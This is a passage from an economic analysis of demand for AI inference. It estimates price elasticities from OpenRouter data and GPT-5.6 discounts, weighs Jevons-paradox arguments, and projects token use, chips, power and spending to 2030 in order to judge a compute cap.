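*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University paper, also covers closed models, with data from August 2025 to February 2026. Posted prices hardly moved, and changes in individual models' prices accounted for only about 0.02 percent of the variation in prices. To get more variation, Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its value models. A group's average price changes when a developer changes a price, but also when users switch to a cheaper model within the group.

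High demand can itself raise prices, so Lisk had to isolate price changes that demand did not cause. Lisk predicted each product's price from the number and quality of competing products, assuming that these affect demand only through the price and the product's position among its rivals. That assumption may not hold, because developers have reason to release strong models where they expect demand to grow.

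The average estimated elasticity was 0.78, but it depends heavily on the size of the market from which OpenRouter draws its users, which nobody has observed. Lisk assumed a market twice as large as the use on OpenRouter. With a market 1.5 times as large, the estimate rises to 1.10, so this assumption can determine whether the estimate is above or below 1.

Lisk's model also implies a much lower elasticity for the platform as a whole than for a single product. If every price on OpenRouter fell by one percent, no product would gain usage at the others' expense, and growth could come only from the assumed outside market. The standard formula for this kind of model gives the platform's elasticity as the price coefficient times the outside share, 0.211 × 0.5, or about 0.1. This figure is not a measurement, because the outside share is assumed and the model removes each week's overall growth before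 estimating anything. But it shows that a product's elasticity can be far from the market's, even within one set of estimates.

Users rarely switch between open and closed models, and this result doesn't depend on the assumed market size. When one product's price rises, demand for other products of the same kind rises about 15 times as much, in percentage terms, as demand for products of the other kind. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with equal benchmark scores, yet had only a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter by December 2025. Either the benchmarks don't measure something users care about, or many users will pass up a very large saving.

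Aubakirova and colleagues' study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens also relates models' use to their cost, after allowing for caching. The tokens come from billions of requests, more than half of them from outside the United States. Comparing models this way can't separate the effect of price from that of quality, a problem that also affects Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.55. The study is more useful as evidence of shifts in demand. Use of open models jumped when developers released DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed higher afterwards. By late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of all use in the study.

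### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Most price changes in these studies were small. A much larger one came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI discounted two of its three new GPT-5.6 models. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that from 27 July to 14 August, customers who bought through OpenRouter got 50 percent off Luna, the cheapest model, and Terra, the middle one. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by roughly 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Together the reductions came to 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Terra.

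Compared with the weeks before, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and daily use of Terra 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, the most powerful model, which had no discount in that period, rose 1.1-fold. For Luna the elasticity is

ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 1.1

The same calculation gives 1.9 for Terra, whose price fell to two fifths of its earlier level. Only the 50 percent discount applied during the first three days, and counting those days at their actual prices changes Luna's figure to 1.3 and Terra's to 2.0. Subtracting Sol's growth lowers each figure by less than 0.15.

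These numbers exceed 1, but they describe two models whose combined share of OpenRouter's tokens was only 0.7 percent before the discounts and rose to 7.8 percent. OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of this gain came from other developers' models and the rest from other OpenAI models.

Other models could lose share without losing use, because the platform's total was growing. OpenAI's tokens "nearly doubled" while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent. If its tokens exactly doubled, the platform's total rose by 15 percent, and token use of all models other than Luna and Terra rose by 6 percent. If OpenAI's tokens rose 1.9-fold, use of those other models grew by only 1 percent. Without the discounts, it might have grown by 11 percent, as Sol's did. In that case, between about half and all of the extra Luna and Terra use replaced use of other models, and the discounts' effect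 on total use could have been close to zero.

The replacement may have reduced computation. Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the three, so it probably performs fewer operations per token than many of the models it displaced. A user who moved a job from a large model to Luna would add to the 13.8-fold rise while reducing the number of operations.

Some of the rise may also have come from customers who had been buying the same models directly from OpenAI and switched to OpenRouter for the 50 percent discount. Such switching would raise OpenRouter's count without increasing worldwide use.

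The OpenRouter discounts ended on 14 August, which doubled the price of both models for its customers, since OpenAI's list-price cuts remained. Over the next six days, daily use was 1.38 times as high as during the discounts. Price alone does not easily explain this increase, because a calculation from those days alone would imply that people buy more AI when it costs more. About 32 percent of customers kept using the models and 18 percent used them at least as much as before, so a small number of large customers must account for the rise. OpenRouter also attributes it to "a few whales". These customers may have spent the discount period testing the models and then moved their main work to them.

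Six days are too few to establish a trend, but the episode shows why a short-run elasticity can be misleading. A discount may lead a company to try a model, and the larger increase in use then comes weeks later at a different price. One reason for such delays, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, is that the fixed costs of AI, which firms pay before they process many tokens, largely determine whether they automate. A firm that has to rebuild its software to use a model won't do so for a one-week price cut, but it may for a price it expects to last.

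### Products designed around cheap tokens

Zhang and Zhang's *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* analyzes the slow response using an economic model of firms that build products on AI. When tokens are expensive, such a firm sends the AI one short request and uses the reply. When tokens get cheap, the firm can redesign the product so that the AI reasons at length, searches its memory, calls other software and checks its own work.

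In the model, a firm chooses how complex to make its product, d. Tokens per unit of output grow in proportion to complexity, as 1 + ξd. Quality grows more slowly, as 1 + φd^ν, where ν is less than 1. The elasticity of demand for tokens is then the sum of two responses to a lower price:

ε = growth in output + growth in tokens per unit of output

If a one percent fall in the price of tokens raises a firm's output by 0.5 percent, the firm's total spending on tokens rises when it also uses over 0.5 percent more tokens per unit of output. An economist who studied only the number of customers served would then see an elasticity of 0.5 and predict a moderate rebound, even though the rise in total spending meant the market was backfiring.

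Zhang and Zhang's simulation gives an elasticity of 1.42. They chose its parameters to fit general facts about the industry and did not estimate them from data on how buyers respond to prices. The formulas almost guarantee a figure above 1. When tokens are very cheap, the best complexity is inversely proportional to the token price, so halving the price doubles the tokens used per unit of output. Redesign alone gives an elasticity of 1, and any growth in output raises it further.

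That result requires quality to keep rising without limit as the product gets more complex. If quality approaches a ceiling, as it would for a translation that is already correct, tokens per unit of output grow more slowly than the token price falls, and the elasticity could be above or below 1. The result also assumes that the finished product's price stays the same. In a competitive market, cheaper tokens would lower that price too, so the firm would have less reason to spend tokens on small improvements.

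Demand for one model is more elastic than demand across the market because buyers switch between sellers, so estimates from a single model overstate the market's response to price. Observing demand for only a short period has the opposite effect, because it misses part of the lasting response. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to correct for it.

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity |
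|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model on the same day | 1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of models on OpenRouter | 0.78, or 1.10 with a smaller assumed market |
| Calculated from Lisk's model | All of OpenRouter, if every price changes together | 0.1 |
| Calculated from OpenRouter's data | GPT-5.6 Luna before and during the discounts | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Calculated from OpenRouter's data | GPT-5.6 Terra before and during the discounts | 1.9 to 2.0 |
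| *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* | Simulated market with redesigned products | 1.42 |

All the market data in this table are compatible with a long-run elasticity for the whole market of either 0.5 or 1.5. When analyzing a cap, it is safer to work out the consequences at both values than to rely on one row.

### Does rising spending prove the Jevons paradox?

Many writers skip these estimates and argue from total spending. They reason that demand must be elastic because companies spend more on tokens as tokens get cheaper. The best-known version is *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* by Slok (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. He notes that the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index has roughly doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, and calls this "Jevons paradox in action".

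Slok describes the index as a measure of total spending on language models, but Salas, a portfolio manager, calls it the average price the market pays per million tokens, weighted by expenditure, in the post *LLM Token Expenditure Index*. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, says it measures the price and mix of token usage. The firm quotes Silicon Data's own explanation that the index can fall when users shift towards more efficient models, which is how an average price behaves.

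An index of this kind can double without any change in total spending. Suppose buyers spend 20 percent of their money on a model that costs $10 per million tokens and 80 percent on one that costs $1. The weighted average is $2.80. If they move to 51 percent and 49 percent, the average rises to about $5.60, although neither price has changed. For the same total spending, buyers now get fewer tokens. If Salas and Citadel Securities are right about the index, it doubled because buyers moved to more expensive models, which isn't evidence of backfire.

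According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while token use grew by 450 percent. Use therefore rose to 5.5 times its earlier level, and spending to 2.75 times.

If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5, but some of the growth may have come from a demand shift. With an elasticity of 1.1, the halved price would account for a 2.1-fold rise and the demand shift for a further 2.6-fold rise. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price would account for a 1.4-fold rise and the demand shift for a further 3.9-fold rise. The spending data fit all three combinations equally well.

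Bain's explanation includes demand shifts, as companies move to newer models for their abilities and agents use more tokens per query because they can take on more complex work. Lisk's data also suggest that demand shifted, since weekly tokens on OpenRouter tripled in half a year while individual models' prices barely changed.

The argument from spending can also give the opposite answer, an elasticity below one. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a corporate payments company. The price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. In August, the top one percent of firms by AI spending cut that spending by nearly 10 percent per employee. If the price they paid fell by a quarter that month, their use per employee rose by about 20 percent, which implies an elasticity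 of about 0.6.

That figure is no more reliable than 2.5. Managers had begun to control AI budgets, which shifted demand in the other direction. Uber, for example, used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month. Ramp's average price also fell partly because firms chose cheaper models, so it reflects buyers' choices as well as sellers' pricing.

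Even investors who favour the Jevons argument find it hard to test. *Jevons or Bust*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that lower prices seem to be driving the growth in paid use, but that "it's a little hard to tell". A convincing test would need a large price change that reached only some buyers, for reasons unrelated to their demand, and lasted long enough for them to redesign their products.

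Forecasts of demand under a cap depend heavily on whether use is growing because tokens are cheaper or because models have new abilities. If cheaper tokens cause most of the growth, a cap that stops prices from falling also removes most of the growth in demand. If new abilities cause it, demand keeps growing under the cap and prices rise. Such a demand shift tightens a binding cap whatever the elasticity, so a regulator who sees use growing has reason to expect pressure on the cap even if the Jevons argument is wrong.

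### The compute shortage of 2026

The 2026 shortage of computing capacity is the closest thing to evidence on how people respond when AI gets scarcer. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that cloud chips were sold out, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as calling the demand Amazon already had for 2028 "striking". Both men's companies sell computing capacity and gain from talk of scarcity. But Citadel Securities, which doesn't sell chips, also described computing, power, cooling and memory bandwidth as binding constraints that summer.

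Token prices moved in both directions, whereas in a textbook shortage they rise until demand fits supply. At the top of the market, Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, and the price of Google's flagship had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. OpenAI cut the price of Luna to $1.20, and by the autumn the software developer Simon Willison listed two newer small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50.

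The high prices are weak evidence of scarcity, since each new flagship is also a better product, and the low prices don't rule scarcity out. If models become more efficient, tokens can get cheaper while operations become more valuable. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* claims gains of this kind, including a 20 percent cut in serving costs from rewriting the low-level programs that run on its chips. Gains of that size would not by themselves account for an 80 percent price cut. Competition probably explains part of the rest, and Axios mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

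Chip rental prices are a better sign of scarcity than token prices because they don't fall when models become more efficient. Renters bid for the right to perform operations, much as they would bid for permits under a cap. A regulator studying a shortage would therefore watch chip rental prices and use token prices to see what users experienced.

Buyers' behaviour changed more clearly than prices did. Amazon and Meta dropped the leaderboards that had encouraged employees to use more tokens. Microsoft cancelled its subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Other companies made a mid-priced model the default. In Ramp's data, the most capable models' share of use fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September.

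Moving to smaller models saves less computation than it might seem to. If a smaller model takes a third of the operations per token, that shift in shares reduces average operations per token by about 8 percent. If a cap stopped computation from growing while demand doubled, users would have to shift much more of their use to smaller models, and eventually give up some tasks as well as quality.

Scarcity would affect some uses more than others. Demirer and colleagues found that users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine optimisation in late 2025, but only $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. These prices are only a lower limit on what users would pay, and some of the cheap uses could be very valuable. Cheap tokens also tend to come from small models, which need few operations. Someone translating with a small model might therefore keep access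 under a cap more easily than someone polishing emails with a flagship model.

Sellers can also ration by making the service worse, as Chinese providers did in 2025 with usage limits and dropped connections. American companies' own spending limits had a similar effect on their employees in 2026. But Uber, for example, set its limit to keep its bill down and could have bought more tokens at the posted price. Under a binding cap, buyers as a group could not get more computation at any price.

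The main difference between a shortage and a permanent legal cap is that supply can keep growing during a shortage. In 2026 the supply of chips was still growing quickly, but more slowly than buyers wanted. Suppose demand at unchanged prices quadruples in a year while the stock of chips triples, and models need as many operations per task as before. With an elasticity of 1.1, the price rises by about 30 percent. If a cap holds supply constant instead, the price rises 3.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the shortage raises the price 1.8-fold and the cap raises it 16-fold. Users could tolerate the 2026 shortage fairly easily, but we can infer little from that about how they would manage under a cap.

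A shortage also raises chip rents, and chipmakers and cloud companies use that money to build the capacity that ends it. Customers already ordering for 2028 expect that capacity to arrive, so they can postpone a project for a year or two. Under a permanent cap, they would have no new capacity to wait for, and the higher prices would go to permit holders, who could not use the money to increase supply. During a shortage, a developer can also move chips from training to serving. A cap on serving would prevent this, even if the chips were idle.

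If a cap is permanent, firms that expect tokens to stay expensive have good reason to redesign their products to use fewer of them. In Zhang and Zhang's model, this is the reverse of how firms respond to cheaper tokens. Demand would then become more elastic over the years, and prices would rise less than the first months suggested. It is uncertain whether firms can undo their earlier changes so easily. A company that has dismissed its translators and rebuilt its work around agents may find it cheaper to pay the higher price than to go back.

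Google has announced a price increase that could provide some evidence of how demand responds to price. Willison reports that two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, will double in price on 1 December 2026. Because the models will stay the same, a fall in their use would be easier to attribute to price than most changes in this market. But it would mainly reflect how readily users switch to competitors, which would also be short of compute under a worldwide cap.

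## Growth in AI use and projections to 2030

Nobody counts all the tokens that AI systems process worldwide. Google and the Chinese government have published some of the longest series of token counts, and both show use growing several-fold a year. Both series mix very different kinds of work, so they are a poor guide to how many operations AI systems perform worldwide now, and an even worse guide to demand for those operations in 2030.

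### Token counts since 2024

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announces at irregular intervals how many tokens the company's services process. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) gives a monthly total of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion one year earlier and 9.7 trillion two years earlier. Google (2025) and Pichai (2025) provide two figures for dates in between. Google also reports traffic through its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. The API figures come from the same speeches, Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

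| Date | All Google services, tokens per month | API, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | |
| July 2025 | Over 980 trillion | |
| October 2025 | Over 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion |
| Early 2026 | | Over 10 billion |
| Spring 2026 | | 16 billion |
| May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion | 19 billion |
| July 2026 | | 22 billion |
| October 2026 | | Nearly 32 billion |

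Google's token total grew about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and nearly 7-fold in the following year. In October 2025, Pichai put yearly growth at more than 20-fold. Percentage growth has slowed a great deal, but Google added far more tokens in the second year than in the first.

Most of the slowdown in the growth of Google's monthly token total had happened by the summer of 2025. The total doubled between May and July of that year, then grew 3.3-fold over the next ten months, a rate of about 4-fold a year. API traffic has grown at a similar pace, rising 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026. Its quarterly growth was roughly 40 to 60 percent, with no clear downward trend. The monthly total probably includes API traffic. If so, the API accounted for about a quarter of the total in both October 2025 and May 2026. At the same share, Google would have processed about 5.5 quadrillion tokens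 in October 2026.

China's figures are in tokens per day. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) gives roughly 100 billion for early 2024. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) cites official figures of just over 1 trillion for the start of 2025, 100 trillion for the end of that year and 140 trillion for March 2026. Use therefore grew about 10-fold in 2024 and nearly 100-fold in 2025. It grew by 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to 3.8-fold a year, which is close to Google's recent pace.

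TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports a much higher figure for China's use, more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) quotes an executive of Tencent, which sells AI services, giving the same level for July. That would mean 3.6-fold growth in three months.

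A change in the counting method seems at least as likely as a real jump to 500 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, China alone would process about 45 quadrillion tokens a quarter, more than the 40 quadrillion that the newsletter Exponential View had estimated for the whole world, a figure Epoch AI cited in May. A Chinese blue book published in November still used the March figure, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). China's National Data Administration, which produces the official count, plans to improve the standards for measuring tokens, as NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push* reports. Until it does, the 500 trillion figure is better treated as an industry claim than as part of the official series.

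### Why token totals mislead

Google's total very likely combines the tokens its models read with those they write. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, only about 130 million of Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second would be output. The distinction matters because writing a token occupies a chip's memory for much longer than reading one.

The total also combines search summaries with the work of agents. More than 2.5 billion people a month see AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, and many of them only wanted a list of links. Google can raise its token count by showing summaries for more searches, even if demand for AI hasn't changed. Agents inflate the count by repeatedly reading their context, as TechNode (2026) notes, even where caching avoids most of the computation. Tokens can also represent sound and video. An analyst quoted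 by Global Times points out that producing a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article.

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that this figure mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor guide to real use or practical value. Computing effort is the right thing to measure for a cap on inference compute, but token counts measure it poorly too, because the compute needed per token varies so much with model size.

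In Kantrowitz's interview *Sundar Pichai*, Google's chief executive said that the company's newest large model, Gemini 4 Argon, had processed almost 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours. That is about 8 trillion a day, or 8 percent of the daily total Google reported in May. If Argon needs ten times as many operations per token as the average of Google's other models, which is only a guess, it would account for nearly half of the total operations.

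Anyone who converts a token total into operations could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Exponential View estimates that the world processes about 5 billion tokens per second. A model with 32 billion active parameters would need 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to process them all, or 2 percent of the peak rate of the chips running at the end of 2025. Yet Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was "supply constrained", and chip rents were rising. Larger models, idle arithmetic units, training and social media feeds must take up much of the other 98 percent, but nobody outside the companies can say in what proportions.

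### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI made the most careful public comparison of growth in inference supply and demand in May 2026. On the supply side, the chips' arithmetic capacity sets the long-run limit because it grows more slowly than their memory bandwidth. The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size, with requests of fixed length, therefore grows about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated that it grows roughly 10-fold a year, based on token totals from Google and Exponential View. To estimate its level, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens would be used if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at the biggest technology companies. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey reported daily use. At Meta, 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which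 Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from an open model such as Kimi K2.6. At these rates, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 6 billion tokens per second for requests of 25,000 input tokens. If demand grows 10-fold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would exceed supply in about five months under the high estimate of demand and in about three years under the low one. For requests of 128,000 input tokens, the high estimate was already eight times what the chips could supply.

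The 10-fold rate now looks too high. Google reported 7-fold growth for the year to May 2026, and its growth since July 2025 has been 4- to 5-fold a year. At 4.6-fold, demand would still grow faster than supply, but starting from the low estimate, it would take about eleven years to catch up instead of three. Epoch AI lists further reasons for doubt: nobody knows whether small or large models account for most of the growth, requests are getting longer, and providers changed their prices over the period.

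Google's token counts also include only the tokens it served, which its chip capacity limits. If its chips grew at the world's rate of 3.4-fold while its tokens grew 7-fold, each unit of chip capacity produced about twice as many tokens as a year before. Google may have used smaller models, cached more, kept its chips busier or moved chips to serving from other work. Served tokens can outgrow chips only while such gains last. Served tokens also understate demand, since some requests went unserved and quotas kept users from making others.

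### How much of the growth is a response to price

With a constant elasticity ε, growth in use splits into the demand shift and the response to lower prices:

growth in use = demand shift × (fall in price)^ε

Suppose use grows 10-fold in a year while prices fall 3-fold, and the elasticity is 1.1, near the middle of the market estimates. The fall in prices alone would raise use by 3^1.1, or about 3.3-fold. The remaining growth, 10 divided by 3.3, or about 3-fold, would come from a shift in demand. The table repeats this calculation for other values, including the 4.6-fold yearly growth of Google's API traffic and Zhu's 1.7-fold yearly fall in list prices at equal capability.

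| Growth in use | Fall in price | Shift if ε = 0.5 | Shift if ε = 1.1 | Shift if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.7-fold | 7.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 4.6-fold | 3-fold | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The last row fits the recent evidence best, because its growth and price figures cover roughly the same period. It implies that demand at unchanged prices grows two- to fourfold a year. The full table spans a much wider range. Over four years, a 3-fold annual increase in this demand compounds to 81-fold, while a 1.4-fold annual increase compounds to less than 4-fold.

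The table measures demand shifts in tokens, while the demand curve for a cap counts finished tasks. If agents do the same jobs but use more tokens on each, the table records a demand shift even though nobody wants more tasks done. The extra tokens still use compute, but better agents could later do the same jobs with fewer.

Google's Gemini app shows the shift more directly. In the year to May 2026, its monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million and daily requests grew more than 7-fold, so requests per monthly user roughly tripled. Falling prices to users can explain little of this growth, since many people use the app free and, according to Epoch AI, the major providers have mostly left their subscription prices alone.

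Falling costs may explain some of the growth in AI use indirectly. A company gives away more AI when each answer costs it less, and Pichai reported in July 2026 that the cost of answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, was the lowest since its launch. If computing operations became scarce, Google would probably tighten the limits on free use. Some of the apparent shift in demand would then turn out to have depended on cheap computation.

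### Converting power into compute

Companies often state their plans for 2027 and beyond in gigawatts, so projecting compute requires a conversion rate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. The same estimates give 0.5 million per gigawatt for 2023 and 0.67 million for 2024, so operations per watt rose by about a third each year. Epoch AI derived the chip numbers from the power figures and an assumed mix of Nvidia chips, so the gain reflects the chips' specifications, not measurements from OpenAI's data centres.

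If the gain continues at the same rate, a gigawatt in 2030 will run about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, with a peak of 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The gain could be faster. Google claims that its eighth generation of AI chips delivers up to twice the performance per watt, but that is a best case for new chips, and data centres keep older chips running for years.

OpenAI forecasts internally that it will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI takes 12 gigawatts as an example, about six times OpenAI's 2025 capacity. With two years of better chips, 12 gigawatts would run about 19 million H100-equivalents, eleven times OpenAI's 2025 compute and more than was running worldwide at the end of that year. The forecast covers capacity that OpenAI hopes to obtain for training and research as well as serving. It reflects the company's expectations of demand but does not measure them.

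### What the world could build by 2030

*Is a compute crunch coming?* includes a chart that projects the supply of serving capacity to 2032, assuming that it continues to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would grow about 450-fold from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030.

Epoch AI's other essay, published five days earlier, gives reasons to doubt that the trend can last so long. Large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates would increase compute purchases about 2.2-fold a year. Total AI spending was also approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output.

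The table compares the 450-fold extrapolation with three slower cases. The two based on spending start from the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers sold in 2025, assume a 70 percent rise in spending in 2026, and ignore chips that wear out. The 100-gigawatt case is an illustration, chosen to equal about 3 percent of the world's average electricity generation. All four cases apply the resulting growth to the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and assume the world's chips are as efficient as OpenAI's.

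| Assumption | Growth in five years | H100-equivalents, end of 2030 | Peak FLOP/s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending is flat after 2026 | 14-fold | 230 million | 2.3 × 10²³ | 60 GW |
| AI gets 100 GW in total | 24-fold | 380 million | 3.7 × 10²³ | 100 GW |
| Spending keeps rising 70% a year | 64-fold | 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 270 GW |
| Capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year | 450-fold | 7.3 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 GW |

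The 450-fold case is hard to believe. It would take more than half of the electricity the world now generates. It would also require AI spending of $27 trillion to $47 trillion in 2030, depending on whether chip performance per dollar improves by 49 or 30 percent a year. Even the lower figure is about a quarter of today's world output. Epoch AI similarly thinks 4-fold growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

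Even 70 percent yearly growth in spending is a bold assumption, because spending would reach about $8 trillion in 2030. Flat spending is closer to what a sceptic about the AI boom would expect, and compute would still grow 14-fold, because companies would keep adding chips and each year's chips would be better. If chips improved by 49 percent a year per dollar, compute would grow 23-fold with flat spending and 115-fold with 70 percent growth. If spending fell, compute would grow less than in any of these cases.

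At full use, the 230 million chips of the flat-spending case could perform about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year and the billion chips of the 70 percent case about 3 × 10³¹, compared with 5 × 10²⁹ for the stock at the end of 2025. Only part of that would go to inference. The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026) reports that the China Telecom Research Institute expects inference to make up 80 percent of China's computing market. Whether the worldwide share is 50 or 80 percent affects the compute available for inference much less than which case in the table occurs.

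### What users might want by 2030

The China Telecom institute also forecasts that China will use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030. The Standard calls this a compound annual growth rate of nearly 12-fold, but a 350-fold rise over four years is about 4.3-fold a year.

A model with 32 billion active parameters uses 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so 35 quintillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That would require roughly 70 million H100-equivalents running at peak all year, several times what the world had at the end of 2025 but less than a third of the stock in the flat-spending case. Smaller models and caching would reduce the requirement, while larger models and idle chips would increase it.

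The forecast that China will use 35 quintillion tokens a year comes from a report on AI infrastructure by a telecoms company's research arm. That is almost 70 million tokens a day for each of the country's 1.4 billion people, including children and pensioners, or about three times the 23 million a day used by each Meta employee in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison. Agents that work around the clock could make this possible, but the people or firms running them would have to find the work worth paying for.

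By the same test, sustained 10-fold annual growth looks absurd. Starting from Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens per second in spring 2026, the world would process about 160 trillion per second by the end of 2030, or 1.7 billion per person per day. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the rate for Google's API, the total would be about 5 trillion per second, or about 50 million per person per day.

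Token totals convert poorly into operations, so comparing growth rates is safer. If tokens grow 4.6-fold a year, the growth in operations depends on how the average number of operations per token changes.

| Operations per token | Growth in operations per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.6-fold | 2,100-fold |
| Fall 1.7-fold a year | 2.7-fold | 145-fold |
| Fall 3.2-fold a year | 1.4-fold | 6-fold |

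The 1.7-fold rate comes from the older estimate of training progress. The 3.2-fold rate comes from Gundlach and colleagues and is probably too high. Both rates are for models of constant quality, but users tend to move to better models when they come out, so the average model in use may not need less compute per token.

Under the spending cases, the world can build perhaps 14 to 64 times its 2025 capacity by 2030. Projected demand would exceed what anyone could build if operations per token fell 1.7-fold a year or less, and fall short of it if they fell 3.2-fold a year. Use cannot grow 145-fold when supply grows 64-fold, so prices would rise, or fall more slowly than in the past, until users made do with the chips that existed. The smaller of the supply and demand projections is therefore the right baseline for judging how much computation a cap would block, because even without a cap users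 could not buy computation on chips that nobody had built.

### What could bend the curve

Capital may be the first constraint on growth. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $31 billion on capital investment in 2022 and planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, a rise of about 60 percent a year. At that pace it would spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2030, although its total revenue was running at about half a trillion dollars a year. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter of 2026, its second such quarter in a row. It issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter, so investors were evidently willing to provide money, but the share price fell 11 percent after the results. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year, so the spending was bringing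 some return.

For now, the largest AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world can, because they can take over chips from others. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent after five years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Projecting the world's compute to 2030 from a single company's growth therefore overstates it.

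Electricity would become a severe limit only if money and chips remained available. At the rate of efficiency gain assumed here, AI's power demand would rise from about 18 gigawatts to 60 if spending stayed flat, and to 270 if spending rose 70 percent a year. If the whole installed stock instead doubled its efficiency every year, as Google's best-case claim might suggest, even the 450-fold expansion would need only about 250 gigawatts, though the financial obstacle would remain.

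The number of users will level off before the number of tokens does. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, over half its population, so that number can at most double. The Gemini app's users more than doubled in the year to May 2026 but grew only about 54 percent in the year to October, when they passed 1 billion. Tokens per user have no such ceiling. Google's own developers used half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion in May, but they work for the company that supplies the tokens and may be the least price-sensitive users in the world. Other companies will keep paying after a trial only if AI saves them money or helps them get more work done, according to Liu Dingding, the analyst quoted by Global Times.

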